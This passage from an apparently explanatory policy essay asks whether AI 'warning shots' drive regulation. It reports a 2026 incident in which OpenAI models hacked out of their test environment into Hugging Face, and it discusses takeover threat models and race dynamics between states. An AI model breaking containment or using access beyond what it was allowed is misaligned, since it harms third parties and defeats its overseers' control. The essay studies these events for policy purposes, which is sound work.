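The incident also did not make legislation faster. Some of the earlier laws had moved very quickly once a text was ready. Illinois passed SB 315 about two weeks after its sponsors announced it, and EU negotiators agreed on their upper tier less than eight weeks after the first outline. SB 53 took 82 days from its expansion in July 2025 to Newsom's signature. After the hack, California needed 120 days just to publish recommendations.

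The legislative calendar explains part of the delay. California's session ended 41 days after OpenAI's disclosure, which left little time to draft new legislation. The proposals of November 2026 are also much more ambitious than SB 53. Even the *Exxon Valdez* spill did not lead to a law until the following year.

The incident had its larger effect on the content of the proposals. Before July, politicians had mostly weakened frontier bills to get them signed. After July, the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 asked for advice on a kill switch, and his administration later recommended state-set standards. California's new proposals could still be weakened, because SB 53 lost its strongest provisions only about a week before the final votes, and the new proposals have not yet been through that stage.

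## Should warning shots be expected to drive policy on catastrophic AI risk?

Five frontier AI laws passed without a triggering incident, and little legislation has so far followed the Hugging Face incident. Both are reasons to doubt the assumption, held by many people who worried about AI before July 2026, that governments would act only after something had gone visibly wrong. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some security experts thought it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make policymakers act.

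### Why people expect an incident to matter

A vivid event can supply attention, proof and political cover at once, whereas the sponsors of the early laws had to find each separately. Proof is probably the most valuable. A sceptic can dismiss a forecast as speculation, but not a break-in with a named victim. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a roundup on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called the hack the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so he was familiar with the idea before the hack.

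Political cover matters most where governments need each other's consent. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that progress on binding international rules has stalled, and that a major crisis could quickly change the political constraints responsible. A disaster might also give the public someone to blame. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post written against more pessimistic views, predicts that AI research would nearly shut down if the media could clearly blame a big technology company's laboratory for millions of deaths.

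Several incidents may also drive policy together, even if none would alone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the hack might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed American officials. This explanation fits the record best, since the political activity of September 2026 followed a hack, several similar disclosures and a resignation.

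### Why an event may not settle the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, doubted that any event would convince everyone. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough. Of the students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference, only 10% responded.

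Yudkowsky attributed this to people's fear of looking foolish in a group. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argued that AI would never produce an equivalent, because each sign of danger would be like smoke under a door, and a respectable expert could always explain it away.

He was writing about how close artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, AI that can match people at practically any mental task, but the Hugging Face hack suggests that his argument also applies to how dangerous AI has become. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, found three readings of the hack within about a week. Enthusiasts admired how capable the models were, and people worried about extinction were horrified by the same capability. Many security specialists saw a company that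 had lowered its safeguards and contained the models poorly.

Klonick, a law professor, favours the security specialists' reading and thinks that which reading people accept affects the remedy they choose. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. In her view, a kill switch would suit a case where the machine was too powerful, but the actual failure calls for containment audits, liability for harm to third parties and compulsory incident reports. So an event can persuade people that action is needed without reducing their disagreement about what to do.

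Yudkowsky may have been too quick to rule out anything that could serve as a fire alarm. Soon after the hack, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the letter made it common knowledge at these companies that their executives accept support for a slowdown. If so, people deliberately produced an effect close to that of a fire alarm.

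Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, had already disputed how much people depend on such alarms. A reader discussing her reply, *Beyond fire alarms*, objected that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a risk materialises, citing COVID-19 and Chernobyl. The five AI laws are modest evidence of such coordination.

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expects governments to fail even after a clear warning. His *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) treated COVID-19 as a practice run. The pandemic killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He argued that a ban should have been easy, because few researchers do such work and no large industry supports it. AI, in his view, is a harder case because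 it has enormous commercial forces behind it and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

Readers of the post replied that COVID-19 is only one case, and nobody has established that the virus came from a laboratory. A disaster that investigators could trace to an AI company would be a better test. Governments have also restrained some things that look harder to control than virus research, including the spread of nuclear weapons. But one reader recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them", and many people want frontier AI. Other readers thought Soares had overlooked developers, who might do more safety work after a scare regardless of what governments did.

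Even a large AI disaster could push policy the wrong way. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes that an effective warning shot must come in time, make a strong and sudden impression, and surprise people. People must also blame AI for it and want less AI as a result. An AI-assisted pandemic might not meet the last two conditions, because investigators might never discover that the attacker had used a model, and governments might decide that they needed more AI to prepare for the next outbreak. Similarly, after the 2025 cyber espionage campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that had helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence.

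The first unmistakable event could also be the catastrophe itself. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survived would come from a weaker system, so they could blame the disaster on that weakness and build something smarter. The damage also would not necessarily grow in proportion to ability, and an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond any human's, would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

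*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that it is now less safe to assume there will be no early warning, partly because current models' abilities are so uneven. The Hugging Face hack supports this, since the models were skilled enough to break into another company but were still detected. They did little damage, but that is less reassuring than it seems. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* compares taking comfort in it to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge.

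*Warning shots*, a 2026 blog post, argues that governments could act on AI risk before anyone dies, because an AI catastrophe would kill politicians too. It predicts that politicians who understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war, and notes that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before seeing one explode. But the nuclear example also counts against the argument, because the American officials who grasped that power early responded by building the bomb, partly because they feared Germany would do so first.

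### Why a worse disaster need not slow a race

David Tan, a finance researcher, builds that fear into a game in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rival states can each deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of an AGI that works safely.
- S is the share of that value that goes to the follower.
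- π is the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- D is the cost of a disaster to each player.
- I is the leader's cost of deployment.

The leader's expected payoff is L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. The follower's is F = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, because a global catastrophe would hurt the follower as much as the leader. A player wants to go first whenever L is greater than F, and the disaster term disappears when one subtracts F from L:

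L − F = (1 − 2S)πV − I

As an invented example, suppose V is 20, I is 1, D is 100 and π is 90%, and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. Leading is worth 18 − 10 − 1 = 7 and following is worth −10, so leading is better by 17. Suppose a warning shot then convinces both players that a disaster would be ten times as bad. With D at 1,000, leading is worth −83 and following is worth −100. Both players expect a large loss, but leading is still better by 17. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy despite an expected loss, and this region widens as D increases.

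A warning shot could also make the players less confident that AGI would be safe, which would reduce the advantage of leading. If their confidence, π, fell from 90% to 60%, the advantage would fall from 17 to 11. But because the prize is so large, the advantage would disappear only if π fell to 5%.

The warning might even speed up the race if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a player puts its own chance of building a safe AGI at 90% and its rival's at 80%. Leading is then better than letting the rival lead by 27 when D is 100 and by 117 when D is 1,000, because a worse disaster gives the player more reason to keep its rival from going first.

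The result depends most on Tan's assumption that waiting makes a player no safer, because the other player deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster. If one player's restraint led the other to hold back too, both would gain time for safety research and D would matter again. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. In that case, a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

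The winner must also take most of the prize. If the follower received half of it, L − F would equal −I, so neither player would want to go first. Tan also assumes that a disaster would harm both players equally and, in the basic version, that they are equally good at safety.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a RAND study that Tan discusses. In their model, players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. A warning shot might therefore help more if it comes early, while rivals can still trust each other to hold back.

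Tan writes in the abstract that warning shots will fail to deter the race, but allows for an exception in the paper. A warning shot could deter the race if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making the leader alone pay for an unsafe deployment. In the first example above, the leader would lose its advantage if it expected to owe more than 170 whenever its system proved unsafe. Tan would require the leader to post the money in advance, since nobody could collect it after an extinction.

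The model is therefore a good reason to doubt that frightened competitors will stop on their own. It doesn't include legislators, so it cannot show whether a frightened legislature would pass a law. A national law could change the incentives for companies in one country, but it would leave the race between countries largely unchanged. Consistent with this, signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for an international effort and did not promise to stop alone.

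### Does law need an incident?

People who say that AI policy depends on a warning shot may mean that governments will pass no law without one, or only that they will pass no strong law without one. Many people also assume that a warning shot would be enough to get such laws passed.

The early frontier AI laws show that at least disclosure laws can pass without a triggering incident, unless every capability demonstration counts as an incident.

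The idea that strong law needs an incident has held up better. California and New York dropped proposed bans on releasing dangerous models, and none of the three American laws lets officials block a release. The EU is the main counterexample, since providers must reduce systemic risk and the Commission can order a model off the market, but nobody yet knows how strictly it will enforce these rules. Outside AI, Britain's embryo law was strict and written largely in anticipation of problems, so strong laws at most tend to need an incident.

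Laws passed before any incident cannot show whether an incident is enough to produce strong law, but later events give some evidence. The 2025 espionage campaign did not stop New York from narrowing its reporting rules, and by early December 2026 the Hugging Face hack had not led any American legislature to impose a new duty on frontier developers. An incident is therefore not enough to produce strong law within a few months, though it may still make such a law more likely over a longer period.

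### How far should five laws move a sceptic?

Suppose someone is 80% confident that governments will not place binding limits on frontier AI, such as a power to block a release, until there is a disaster. Five governments then pass disclosure laws before any disaster has happened. How much should that person's confidence fall? All numbers here are illustrative.

Disclosure laws are compatible with the sceptic's view, so they are only weak evidence against it. Governments willing to set limits early should also be more willing to require disclosure. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of passing a disclosure law if the sceptic is right and a 70% chance if the sceptic is wrong. Each law then raises the odds that the sceptic is wrong by a factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4.

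Confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If the five laws were independent, each would lower the odds by a factor of 1.4, and all five together by about 5.4. That would leave odds of about 0.74 to 1, or 43% confidence.

But the laws are closely linked, because the states copied from each other and some companies and experts worked on several of the laws. If the five laws count as only two independent observations, the odds fall by a factor of 1.96 and confidence falls to 67%.

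The sceptic should also count the stricter proposals that failed in the same period, including SB 1047 and New York's original ban on dangerous deployments. A sceptic would have expected these failures. If someone with the opposite view would have given them a 70% chance, they raise the odds of the sceptic's view again, to about 2.9 to 1. The sceptic's confidence ends at 74%, only about six points below where it started.

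A bolder sceptic, who was 80% sure that no frontier AI law of any kind would pass without a disaster, should lower their confidence much further. If the chance of seeing an apparent exception is 5% when that view is right and 60% when it is wrong, a single such law cuts their confidence to 25%.

The definition of a "binding limit" matters more than this arithmetic. If the EU's duty to reduce systemic risk counts as one, the first sceptic is wrong, whatever the American states did.

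### Early laws as groundwork

Even if the early laws are weak, they may be worth passing because they create definitions, reporting channels and offices that legislators can strengthen after an incident. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 in roughly this way, as a first step that produces evidence for the policy that should follow.

Evidence from other fields offers some support. Chatham House studied the responses to the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and COVID-19. It concluded that governance after a crisis works best when it uses existing institutions and monitoring, and that attempts to build these from scratch afterwards are likely to fail. Three cases are too few to show how often this is true, but the mechanism is plausible and similar to Kingdon's.

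California's response to the Hugging Face hack partly fits. The state already had an office for legislators to question, a statute for the attorney general to enforce, and a definition of "critical safety incident" that had visibly failed. Within weeks, OpenAI and Newsom could each propose specific changes to it. Congress had no frontier law to amend and passed nothing, though party divisions and a hostile White House would have made legislation difficult anyway.

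The reporting channel failed because the law's definition did not cover the hack. Officials may find it easier to do nothing when they can point to a narrow definition than when they have no definition at all.

A more serious objection is that weak laws reduce the demand for stronger ones. Legislators can tell voters that they have dealt with AI, and companies that have paid to comply will defend the rules they know. Klonick warns that whatever mechanism regulators choose will be expensive to replace. Her example is the cookie notice on websites, which has survived even though people know it is fairly ineffective.

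If early laws generally had this effect, interest should have faded after California passed SB 53. Instead, Illinois added audits to California's text, and California's governor was asking for stronger rules a year after signing SB 53. New York is better evidence for the objection, because California's milder law gave Governor Hochul an alternative to the stronger bill her legislature had passed.

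Federal preemption could prolong that effect. The draft Great American AI Act would bar state laws about AI development for three years, so states could not raise the standard after an incident during that period.

The early laws are useful groundwork only where legislators remain free to build on them. California will be the best test in 2027, because it has an incident, an existing law and a set of detailed recommendations. If the legislature passes nothing stronger because opponents persuade it that SB 53 is already enough, the objection that early laws hinder stronger ones will look right.

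### What preparing for an incident involves

After a crisis, governments tend to adopt policies that are ready and look easy, so preparation starts with a draft. Chatham House cites the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. American officials had led the drafting of a full text years before governments were ready to agree. For AI, Chatham House recommends settling a treaty's scope and main obligations in advance and writing the rest in modules that negotiators can adapt to whatever happens.

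A draft alone will not be enough. *When have warning shots led to international*, a study of past agreements, lists other conditions that helped, such as clear evidence of the cause, harm that crosses borders, and governments whose interests already align.

Governments can also agree on thresholds beforehand. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes the "if-then commitments" that some developers have adopted, in which a dangerous capability triggers a specified safety measure. Nobody has to predict when the capability will arrive. Chatham House suggests a similar approach for governments, in which defined conditions would trigger emergency powers to demand data or restrict a system. Those powers would remain subject to the courts.

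Thresholds partly solve Yudkowsky's problem, because officials who have already agreed on how to respond to a sign do not need to agree on what it means. They can still argue about whether an event has met the threshold, as California's experience shows, so the wording has to cover near misses.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes requiring developers to prepare a "national security case" for each system and report any event that weakens a claim in it. If OpenAI had claimed in such a case that its test environment was secure, it would have had to report the hack even though nobody was hurt.

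Someone must then investigate the incident. The same proposal draws on the American bodies that investigate aviation accidents and regulate nuclear plants. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, examined the Hugging Face hack within limits set by OpenAI. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, has called for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and a defined government response, all in place before the next major incident.

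Investigators would also learn more if they had access before anything went wrong. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) proposes running release tests on a company's best internal models every quarter or so. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also suggests eventually adapting the "resident examiners" whom bank regulators station inside major banks.

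A government can start preparing for AI emergencies without a frontier AI law. China already treats AI security incidents as part of its general emergency system, which covers prevention, early warning, response and recovery, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI agenda, goes much further and recommends building the legal and technical means to halt frontier development before there is the political will to use them.

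An unprepared government has poor choices. A Lawfare article about Mythos warned that future jumps in capability could leave officials able only to crack down or to accept a model's role in society. But people can also prepare for the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares note that American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks as an opportunity to do it, although the attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan. They cite this as a precedent for a minor AI disaster leading to a ban on superintelligence. The same example is a reason to publish drafts and thresholds early, so critics have time to check whether the remedy fits the danger.
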